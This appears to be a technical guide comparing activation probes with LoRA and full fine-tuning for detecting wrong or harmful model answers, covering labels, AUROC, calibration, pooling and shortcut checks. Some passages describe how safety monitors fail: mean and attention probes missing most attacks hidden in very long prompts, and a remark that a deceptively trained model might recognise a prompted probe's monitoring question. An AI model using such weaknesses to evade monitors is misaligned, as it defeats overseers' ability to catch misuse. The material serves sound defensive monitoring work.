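# Probes versus Fine-Tuning for Making Language Models More Reliable: Cost, Data and Performance across Datasets

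## The two approaches and how to compare them

Large language models sometimes write false or harmful text. Developers who want a model to be more reliable for a particular use can train a probe or fine-tune the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes, and the model itself stays unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its parameters. Both approaches need labeled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong. They differ in cost, in how many examples they need, and in how well they work on material unlike those examples.

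Suppose a company's support assistant answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them wrongly, and the company has 3,000 earlier answers graded by staff. To build a probe, an engineer runs each graded question and answer through the assistant's model, saves some of the model's internal numbers, and fits a classifier that predicts the grade from them. The assistant still gives 100 wrong answers, but each answer now has a score that estimates how likely it is to be wrong. If staff check the 150 most suspect answers before they are sent and catch 60 wrong ones, 40 wrong answers reach customers instead of 100.

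With fine-tuning, the engineer has a choice about what to do with the same 3,000 grades. She can train a copy of the model to grade answers, in which case the copy does the probe's job with far more adjustable parameters. Or she can train the assistant itself towards the kind of answer that staff marked right, in the hope that the 100 errors fall to, say, 70. (All of these figures are invented for the example.)

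### Activations, probes and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for it, called an activation or hidden state. The model's weights determine how each layer turns the activations it receives into new ones. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each text. A probe learns from the activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and, as a result, the activations. Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model that Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) both probed and fine-tuned in *Opening LLM Judges*, has 40 layers, 5,120 numbers in each activation and about 23.6 billion weights.

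A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. It works only if the model already represents something related to correctness in a form that a weighted sum can detect. A neural probe uses a small neural network instead, so it can use combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two kinds on a single model with 7 billion parameters.

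Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a great deal of computation and memory. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) lists two further drawbacks: a greater risk of overfitting (learning the quirks of the examples) when there are few examples, and a complete new set of weights to store and manage for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, was a response to these drawbacks. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains a correction to each, assuming that the correction is approximately "low-rank", meaning that the product of two thin matrices can approximate it. The added matrices are called an adapter. Several adapters can share one base model, so the support company could keep one for grading answers and another for writing them.

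Partial retraining is a middle option between probes and LoRA. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer of a model to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Such a detector shares its earlier layers with the model it monitors and needs its own copy of only the retrained part.

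| Method | What training adjusts | What stays fixed | Effect on the assistant's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant | The whole model | None |
| Small neural probe | The weights of a small separate network | The whole model | None |
| Partial retraining | A copy of the last layer or layers | The earlier layers, which both versions share | None, as long as the original last layers still write the answers |
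| LoRA | Small matrices added to the model's weight matrices | The original weight matrices | Answers can change whenever the adapter is switched on |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Nothing | Answers can change, unless the company runs the original as a second model |

Papers do not use these names consistently. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses "LoRA probes" to mean a linear probe together with adapters in the layers below it. This is fine-tuning by the definitions above, because the adapters change what the model computes. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) uses "linear probing" to mean training only the model's own final readout.

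### Detecting bad answers and producing fewer of them

A detector shows the company which answers are probably wrong but does not correct them. A probe can only detect, and the same is true of a model fine-tuned as a classifier, however many of its weights have changed. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Their method uses one model to answer the questions and a separate one to estimate the uncertainty, and they added a penalty during training to keep the second close to the first.

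Reducing bad answers requires either changing the model or acting on a probe's score. Obeso and colleagues acted on the score by stopping the model mid-answer and having it decline the question as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. This makes wrong answers rarer but also withholds some that would have been right. Scores can also guide training. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), probes detect made-up names and facts as the model writes, and other probes grade its attempts to correct or retract them. Training then uses those grades to change the model.

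Developers who guard against misuse usually train the model to refuse harmful requests and also add separate classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the training, which uses feedback from people or AI raters, as the first line of defence. The classifiers flag misuse that the training does not stop.

Finding a model's errors and reducing them are different jobs, and a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about the other. If a fine-tuned classifier finds more errors than a probe, that does not show that fine-tuning the assistant would have made it more accurate. And if fine-tuning the assistant cuts its errors from 100 to 70, a probe could still help find the remaining 70. The two jobs overlap only when the model's output is itself a grade. For example, Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a model that judges which of two answers is better. Fine-tuning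 changed the model's judgments directly, and their probe offered a substitute for those judgments.

### Where the labels come from

The grades that a method learns from are its labels, and the number of graded examples it may use is its label budget. Labels can come from a program that checks responses against known answers, from people, or from another language model. A language model that grades responses is called a judge, whether it scores single answers or picks the better of two.

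Checking against known answers is safe for multiple-choice questions but unreliable for free text, since a program that looks for "New York City" will mark "NYC" wrong. Kapoor and colleagues measured how far several automatic graders' estimates of a model's accuracy were from human graders' estimates on five school and university subjects. Searching for the correct string was off by 16.8 percentage points on average, GPT-3.5 Turbo by 8.7 and GPT-4 by 4.5. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in these totals, so the disagreement on individual answers may well be larger. Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that human annotators agree with one another at a rate of 0.646 on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers.

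Judges can also be wrongly swayed by features such as an answer's position, length and style, according to Mukherjee and Sitaram. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search as a judge to mark made-up names, dates and citations, and measured how often it erred. It agreed with a human annotator in 84% of 50 cases. In a test on text with planted errors, it found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.

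Error rates like these make a "wrong" label less reliable when wrong answers are rare. If a judge with those two rates graded the support assistant's 1,000 answers, it would mark about 81 of the 100 wrong answers as wrong, but also about 142 of the 900 right ones. Nearly two thirds of the answers it marked wrong would be right.

A probe and a fine-tuned model learn from the same labels, so both inherit these errors. Strictly speaking, both learn to predict the grader's label rather than whether the answer is correct. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise, which more examples help to average out. More examples don't correct a consistent bias. If the grader tends to approve long answers, a probe or model trained on its labels will do the same after enough training.

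When training and test labels come from the same source, test results can hide the fact that a probe has learned that source's interpretation of a concept. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label both their training and test data. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one. They checked subsets by hand and found substantial agreement, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

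### AUROC, calibration error and distribution shift

Most studies of detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a wrong answer) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Say a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

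AUROC doesn't directly measure how many false alarms the company will have to deal with. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 70 of them and flags a tenth of the right answers raises 160 flags, 90 of them false. Many researchers therefore also report the share of bad cases caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. Obeso and colleagues fix the rate at 10%, and McKenzie and colleagues at a much stricter 1%.

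Calibration is about whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated system gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, as Kapoor and colleagues do, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

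ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |conf_j − acc_j|

where n_j is the number of answers in bin j, N the total, conf_j the average confidence in the bin and acc_j the share that were right. Suppose the assistant states 95% confidence for 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 90% confidence for the other 400, of which 330 are right. The first bin has no gap, because 570 out of 600 is 95%. In the second, 330 out of 400 is 82.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. The calibration error is 0.4 × 7.5, or 3 points.

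An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it states 90% confidence for every one of its 1,000 answers and 900 are right, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the confidences don't help find the errors. The opposite failure, where the confidences order the answers well but are too high or too low, is easier to repair. A developer can rescale them afterwards using some held-out labels, without changing the order.

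Distribution shift is a difference between the data a method was trained on and the data people use it on. Suppose all 3,000 graded answers are about billing, the assistant gets 90% of billing questions right, and the detector's average confidence is accordingly 90%. The company then launches a new product, and the assistant gets only 700 of the next 1,000 questions right. If the detector's average confidence stays at 90%, its calibration error is at least 20 percentage points. Its AUROC could still be 0.85 if the signs of a wrong answer are the same for both products, or it could drop to 0.6 if the detector had learned cues specific to billing.

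Shifts come in several forms. Kapoor and colleagues tested changes of subject, changes of format (from multiple choice to free answers and back), and questions that have no answer. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested mainly on real ones. A model update is also a shift, and it may leave a probe out of date even when the questions stay the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) emphasises that a probe depends on how one particular version of a model represents things.

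### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of a probe with fine-tuning would use the same labels, base model, test items and tuning effort for both. It would not hold compute equal, because people choosing between the methods also want to compare how much compute each one needs.

Equal labels means the same number of labels from the same source, and the count should include labels used to choose settings as well as those used for training. Matching the count can require an artificial limit on training data. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) proposes a method that needs only 100 labelled examples, so it also trains linear probes on exactly 100. This is fair to the proposed method, but it is weak evidence of how a probe would perform with the support company's 3,000 examples.

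The base model matters because a probe can draw only on what its model already represents, and a larger model may represent more. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on a model with 70 billion parameters with fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion. This comparison is sensible for an operator who already runs the large model and wants a monitor that adds little computation, but it cannot separate the effect of the method from that of model size. In one experiment they also gave their probes extra labelled examples from the test domains but, as they note, did not try the same with the fine-tuned models.

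Testing both methods on the same items is the easiest condition to meet. It also allows a more sensitive analysis, because one can count the items that only one method gets right.

Most comparisons fall short on tuning effort. Mukherjee and Sitaram hold the other three conditions equal in their main comparison, with 3,349 labels, one model and 590 test items for both methods. But they used a standard fine-tuning recipe without adjusting it, and they explicitly do not claim that a probe beats fine-tuning done well. Kapoor and colleagues likewise trained their probes and LoRA versions on the same base models and labels, and kept LoRA at its default settings. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* uses settings chosen as representative, with no search for the best ones, and applies full fine-tuning only to the two smaller of its four models. McKenzie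 and colleagues did search for better settings, though not exhaustively, and found that their fine-tuned models varied considerably between random starting points.

Few studies meet all four conditions. Skipping the tuning probably hurts fine-tuning more than it hurts probes. Fine-tuning has more settings to get wrong, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the size of the adapter, and a bad choice can damage abilities the model already had. A linear probe has few settings and cannot damage the model. An untuned fine-tune that loses to a probe may therefore have lost because of poor settings. If it wins anyway, as LoRA did for Kapoor and colleagues on free-text questions, better tuning would most likely have widened the gap.

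## Training a probe on frozen activations

A linear probe has only a few settings, mainly the layer to read, the way to combine tokens, the penalty on large weights and the threshold for raising a flag, but a poor choice can lower accuracy by several points. The support company's engineer has to choose them all using her 3,000 graded answers. She might train on 2,000, use 500 as validation data for choosing settings, and hold out the last 500 for the final test.

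The probe's formula, which Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, also take as their starting point, is

p = σ(w · z + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here z is a single activation vector that represents the whole answer, w holds one learned weight for each entry of z, and b is a learned constant. The raw score is s = w · z + b, and the sigmoid σ turns it into a probability p.

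Suppose a toy model's activations have three numbers each, and the three tokens of an answer have activations (3, 0, 1), (1, 2, −1) and (2, 1, 3). Their average is z = (2, 1, 1). If w = (0.5, −1, 0.8) and b = −0.3, the raw score is 1 − 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and p = 0.62, so the probe estimates a 62% chance that the answer is wrong.

### Saving activations and choosing a layer

To collect the data, the engineer only needs to run the frozen model once over each graded question and answer, without generating new text. She should keep the deployed assistant's format, including any system instructions, because each activation depends on all the text before it.

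One forward pass can supply activations from several layers. Agarwal (2026) saved activations from three layers of each model this way in *PoolBench*, a comparison of ways to combine tokens. Combining the tokens' activations before saving them reduces storage. For 3,000 texts of 400 tokens, saving every token's activation from one layer takes about 12 gigabytes if each activation has 5,120 numbers at two bytes each, while saving one averaged vector per text takes 31 megabytes.

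The last layer is often not the best one to probe. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed every layer of 25 models on 13 datasets. For the encoder models, which read a whole text at once instead of writing it word by word, the best layer beat the last by 3 percentage points on average. Some of that gain is luck, because the best layer was picked after the results were known. Choosing a layer by the geometry of the activations, without labels, recovered 1.2 of the 3 points. The best layer also depended on how the probe combined tokens. It was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs when the probe averaged the tokens, but late in the model in 67% of runs when the probe read a single summary token. The models were mostly small, with at most 581 million weights in the main comparison.

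In large chat models, probes seem to work best on layers in the second half of the network. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that a layer about 75% of the way through a version of GPT-4o was roughly optimal. Agarwal got the best results from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a layer two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-9B and one halfway through Mistral-7B. Cunningham and colleagues found that probe quality stayed high up to the final layer. Because the best layer varies this much, it makes sense to try five or six layers from the midpoint onwards and choose the one that performs best on validation data.

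### Reducing many tokens to one score

An answer has hundreds of activations per layer, and the probe needs one score. Engineers call this step pooling. With h_t for the activation at token t, and T tokens in all, the common rules are:

- Mean: z = (1/T) Σ h_t
- Last token: z = h_T
- Exponential moving average (EMA): m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1), starting from m_0 = 0, where s_t is the probe's score for token t after the sigmoid. The final score is the largest m_t.
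- Attention: s = Σ a_t (v · h_t), with weights a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k), where training sets both vectors q and v

With the mean, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the raw scores. The three toy tokens have raw scores of 2.0, −2.6 and 2.1, which average to 0.5, as before. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token before averaging and uses the separate scores to draw heat maps of a text. Last-token pooling with the same weights would give the toy answer a raw score of 2.1, or 89%. The reason to use the last token is that, in a model that reads from left to right, only its activation can draw on the entire text.

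The mean has a serious weakness when the probe must find something short in something long. Suppose ordinary tokens have a raw score of −2 and dangerous ones +4. Suppose also that an attention probe has learned a q that gives each high-scoring token about 400 times the weight of an ordinary one (e^6, to be exact). The final scores, with α = 0.5 for the moving average, are then:

| Text | Mean | EMA | Attention |
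|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 20 dangerous | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 tokens, 20 dangerous | 0.126 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 tokens, 20 dangerous | 0.119 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 tokens, all harmless | 0.119 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 tokens, harmless, one stray token at +4 | 0.120 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

In the 2,000-token text, the mean of the raw scores is (20 × 4 − 1,980 × 2) / 2,000 = −1.94. This gives an output of 0.126, too close to the 0.119 for harmless text for any threshold to be useful. Attention works better, but it also fails once there are enough ordinary tokens to outweigh the dangerous ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a mean probe similarly missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, and an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88%. The moving average finds the passage at any length, but a single stray token raises its output from 0.12 to 0.55,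 and longer texts contain more stray tokens.

The choice matters less for texts of ordinary length. Agarwal compared 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as hedging and academic tone, in passages mostly of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.04 and 0.11. The last token of a truncated passage is often an arbitrary word, which may partly explain its lower score.

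The best way to summarize activations across tokens varies between studies. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), accuracy was one percentage point lower with the last token than with the mean. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while taking the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens worked best for social and governance content. Tillman and Mossing found that taking this maximum made a probe on ordinary activations worse, and that a mean of rescaled activations did much worse than the last token. The engineer should therefore test at least the mean and the last token on her own data.

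Scoring with a probe differently from how it was fitted can hurt performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, used them to score every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than last-token scoring in every case. EMA probes also change the rule between training and use, but they start from weights fitted to the mean across tokens, so every position contributes to the fit.

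### Fitting, calibration and the threshold

Training chooses w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy loss plus a penalty:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the toy answer is in fact wrong, its loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47. Ignoring the penalty, gradient descent changes the weights by (y − p)z times a step size. With a step size of 0.5 that adds 0.19 × (2, 1, 1) to w and 0.19 to b. The raw score rises from 0.5 to about 1.8, and p from 0.62 to 0.86. Repeating this over all the examples until the loss stops falling gives the finished probe.

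With 5,120 weights and 2,000 training answers, a probe can usually separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly on the training data, even if the labels are random. A penalty on large weights makes the probe rely less on accidents of the sample. Software often sets the penalty through a parameter called C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Tillman and Mossing found that 0.001 worked best for ordinary activations, while Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the common default of 1. The best C depends on the scale of the activations, so the engineer should first rescale each number in them to a standard spread, using only the training data, and then try powers of ten for C.

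When positive examples, such as spam, are rare, discarding negative ones to balance the classes makes probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors with 1 to 10 spam emails and either a matching number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. The larger set raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes, and the gain was 0.055 in a similar test on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared. Doubling the spam examples with ones written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

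Oldfield and colleagues start from a fitted linear probe and add products of activations to its formula, one degree at a time, to catch patterns that a weighted sum misses. This raised accuracy by up to 10% on some models and categories of harmful prompt. The linear probe is still the sensible first attempt, since its result shows how much a more complicated probe could gain.

The next step is to calibrate the scores. A simple method called Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and c, on the validation data and replaces σ(s) with σ(a·s + c). If the probe is overconfident, a is below 1, which pulls the probabilities towards 50%. The constant c can correct for a training set with too many wrong answers. Suppose the engineer trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but only 10% of answers are wrong in use. The odds of a wrong answer are then 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so she should subtract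 ln 9, or about 2.2, from every raw score. The toy answer's score falls from 0.5 to −1.7, and its estimated probability of being wrong falls from 62% to 15%.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold can be set from costs. If a staff check costs $2 and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $20, checking is worthwhile when the probability that the answer is wrong, p, is above 2/20, or 10%. If staff can check only 150 answers in 1,000, the threshold is the score that 15% of validation answers exceed. The Gemini team chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which flagging ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as missing an attack. They also used different kinds of traffic for validation and testing, so that the threshold could not perform well just because the two were similar.

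### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

A plain probe reads whatever activations the model produces while processing the text. A prompted probe adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reads the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. Answering requires the relevant information, so the activation at that token is more likely to contain it. Cunningham and colleagues' "suffix probes" work the same way.

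Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI tested the idea on a GPT-4o snapshot using 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, about 10,000 of the model's own answers to difficult factual questions, and about 10,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment. They compared prompted probes with plain last-token probes and with the model's direct answer, measured as the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No".

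They also tested probes on sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation using a few features from a large dictionary, here about 64 out of roughly half a million. The probe takes each feature's highest value in the text and keeps the 1,000 features that differ most between the two classes.

Prompted probes needed the fewest labels, and their lead over plain probes narrowed as the training set grew. With many examples, every kind of probe could beat the model's direct answer, by a large margin on the factual questions. That test was probably easier than real use, because Tillman and Mossing removed borderline cases by keeping only the questions on which the five sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

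The tests covered two kinds of distribution shift, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations, each for harassment and violence. For a given score on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat plain probes on unfamiliar data in all four cases. Autoencoder probes did worse than plain ones in two of the four. Combining prompts with autoencoder features brought little further gain.

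They therefore suggest starting by asking the model directly when there are few or no labels and enough compute for an extra pass through the model. With more labels, a prompted probe is a better use of that extra pass. If there is no room for extra computation when the monitor runs, but someone can train an autoencoder beforehand, its features are worth trying. If neither is possible, a plain probe still improves steadily with more data. Unlike a plain probe, a prompted probe adds a monitoring question, which a model trained to deceive might recognise and respond to.

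They did not compare their methods with fine-tuning. They mention anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks.

### Plain probes, prompted probes and fine-tuning on one model

Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, supply the missing comparison, though on a much smaller and older model. They trained probes and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer encoder, on the same labels, and chose the settings of every method on the same validation examples. The tasks were mostly to classify short English texts by sentiment or topic. They developed their methods on eleven of the datasets and kept six for a cleaner check. Each method trained separately on every dataset, so the six test whether the recipes work on new tasks, not whether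 a trained classifier survives a shift. Average accuracy in percent was:

| Method | 11 development tasks, 512 labels | 11 development tasks, 8,192 labels | 6 new tasks, 512 labels | 6 new tasks, 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, no classifier | 87.4 | 87.6 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Plain probe, last layer | 87.2 | 91.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Prompted probe, last layer | 90.1 | 92.5 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
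| Probe on 16 prompts and 12 layers | 92.5 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| LoRA | 93.4 | 94.6 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.2 | 94.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 |

Fine-tuning beat the probes in every column. LoRA led the plain probe by 6 to 7 points with 512 labels and by 3 to 4 with 8,192. Adding a single prompt closed much of that gap and brought the probe within a point of LoRA on the new tasks with 512 labels. Prompting helped most when there were few labels, as Tillman and Mossing also found. With 64 labels on the development tasks, the plain probe averaged 77% and the prompted probe 86%, while the model's own answer was already at 87%.

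For the "512 labels" column, every method also used up to 1,024 more labelled examples to choose its settings, so a developer would need about 1,500 in all to reproduce it.

Part of the gap came from how the probes read the model. Uddin and colleagues' own method also leaves the model frozen, but it reads the text through 17 passes and selects from 113 candidate classifiers. Its average score was slightly higher than LoRA's in all four columns, although the difference on the six new tasks was too uncertain to be conclusive. When a simple probe scores below LoRA, the frozen model may well contain the missing information in a form the probe didn't reach. With 8,192 labels, the frozen method did score 1.3 points lower on the new tasks than a version of full fine-tuning that trains the model through a prompt.

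Freezing the model did not make the classifiers more robust when the source of the reviews changed. In a test of an earlier version of the method, each classifier was trained with 512 labels from one of six sentiment datasets and tested on reviews from other sources. The frozen method averaged 90.2%, LoRA 91.0% and full fine-tuning 91.1%.

### Checking that the probe has not learned a shortcut

A probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with the labels. If wrong answers tend to be long, it may learn to detect length and still do well on a test set with the same tendency. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an example involving probes trained to detect whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from a real user. Test prompts usually have multiple-choice options or a fixed layout, so the probes may have detected the format. Earlier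 researchers had read the probes' success as evidence that models know when someone is testing them.

Devbunova first removed length as a clue. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the user prompts 113, so she sampled user prompts until the two length distributions matched. A probe trained on these data separated test prompts from user prompts almost perfectly. She then had a language model rewrite real users' requests in the layout of a test. The probe had learned the layout, so it classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts.

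Training a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout reduced the error on rewritten user requests to 7.2%, and the probe recognised every conversational test prompt. However, the training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise those sources.

Several simpler checks can reveal similar problems. One is to train a classifier on surface features alone, such as the answer's length, its position in a list or its word counts. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.70 and the probe gets 0.75, most of the probe's apparent skill could come from length. The probe should be compared with the strongest simple predictor available. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which uses a probe to predict when misleading shortcuts in physics questions will sway a model, reports that the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of word counts.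 Adding activations to a combination of other predictors raised AUROC by 0.067, with an uncertainty interval that just included zero.

The engineer can also remove a surface feature, such as answer length, before fitting the probe. For each of the 5,120 numbers, she uses the training data to estimate how much it changes with length, then subtracts that part. If one number rises by 0.02 per token, she subtracts 1.0 from it for an answer 50 tokens longer than average. A probe that still works after this doesn't depend on a linear effect of length, though it could still use a nonlinear one. The subtraction may also remove useful information if the assistant gives longer answers when it is likely to be wrong.

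Shuffling the labels tests the procedure more than the probe. The engineer assigns the labels at random, repeats every step, and should get an AUROC near 0.5 on held-out data. A higher figure means that information is leaking from the test set. If the data has groups of examples that share a label, the shuffle has to give every example in a group the same random label. Tillman and Mossing kept all five answers to each factual question on the same side of the split, because the five had the same label. Otherwise a probe could have memorised the questions, and shuffling the labels by whole question would have exposed the leak. Shuffling cannot reveal a shortcut such as length, because it also breaks the link between length and the label.

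The most demanding of these checks is to hold out a whole dataset. The engineer can train on billing questions and test on questions about another product, then swap them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a systematic version, in which a probe is trained under each combination of conditions and tested under all the others. A probe that does well only under the conditions it was trained on has probably learned something specific to them.

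Checking a probe sometimes shows how to improve its training data. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a probe predicted the colour of node A in a diagram from small patches of the image. It scored 100% on some patches by outputting whatever colour was there, without finding node A. The remedy was to add training diagrams with no node A, labelled "not applicable".

### Random seeds and the test set

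A logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, so repeating the fit on the same data gives the same probe. The results change only when the training examples change, so Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated their main experiments over 10 random splits. Attention probes and small neural networks also depend on their random starting weights, so developers commonly train several and either average their scores or keep the one that does best on validation data.

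The Gemini team trained each of its probes from 100 random seeds. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data, rather than the median seed, lowered test error by 0.003 in the median case. Changing the pooling rule helped more, since moving from a linear mean probe to the best design lowered test error by 0.039. Fine-tuning results can vary more from run to run. In Uddin and colleagues' main experiments, 20 of 264 LoRA runs and 4 of 264 full fine-tuning runs gave every text the same label, although choosing the learning rate on validation data removed nearly all of these failures.

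The seed with the best test score often scored much higher than the one the Gemini team chose using validation data. Reporting that best score would have been misleading, and so would choosing layers or token positions by their test scores. The engineer's 500 test answers include about 50 wrong ones, so an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04. If she tried 40 layers with four pooling rules, and all 160 combinations were equally good and had independent errors, the best would look about 0.1 better than it was. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the true inflation would be smaller, but it could still exceed the difference between a probe and LoRA.

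Agarwal avoided this by using training data to choose each model's layer, with simple averaging as the pooling rule, before ranking the other pooling rules. Devbunova reported results for layers throughout the second half of the model, and the same failure appeared in all of them. With only a handful of positive examples, there may be none to spare for validation, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance, taking the layer for one model from earlier work.

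Choosing a probe using validation data from a single source can also favour one that does poorly on data from other sources. Uddin and colleagues first chose among classifiers using only the validation set. They then added predictions for the training examples, each made by a classifier that had not been trained on that example. This barely changed accuracy on data similar to the training data, but for classifiers trained on 8,192 film-review sentences and tested on full-length reviews from other sources, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 92.5%.

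## Fine-tuning with labels or a judge

To fine-tune a model, the support company's engineer has to choose which weights to update and what to train the model to output. She then has to keep the model close to its starting point and test it for side effects. She can split her 3,000 graded answers as she did for the probe.

### Choosing which weights to update

In partial retraining, the engineer trains only a copy of the model's last layer or layers, which then produces the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers of a model and found no clear trend as the number grew, so one layer is a reasonable start. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, depended strongly on the number of layers trained, so they made the rate inversely proportional to that number. For example, the rate for the last 10% of the layers was ten times the rate for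 the whole model.

Cunningham and colleagues' validation data was a poor guide for comparing partial with full retraining. The partly retrained classifiers had a much higher validation loss than fully retrained ones that did equally well on the test prompts, which included unfamiliar kinds of attack. The researchers suggest that the partly retrained classifiers generalised better because they were built on a larger model.

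LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds a trained correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W contains. Doubling the rank doubles this count. B starts as all zeros, so the correction BA is zero at first and the model behaves as it did before training. The constant α controls the strength of the correction. Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32, which multiplies BA by 4.

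The engineer also has to choose which matrices to give an adapter. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, put one on every linear layer. They cite earlier evidence that this matches full fine-tuning, while adapting only two of the attention matrices performs worse.

Full fine-tuning doesn't involve these decisions, but it needs a much smaller learning rate than LoRA. Mukherjee and Sitaram used 0.000006 for their 24-billion-parameter judge. For LoRA, Kapoor and colleagues used 0.0001, and *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) used 0.0002 to train judges of how novel a research idea is.

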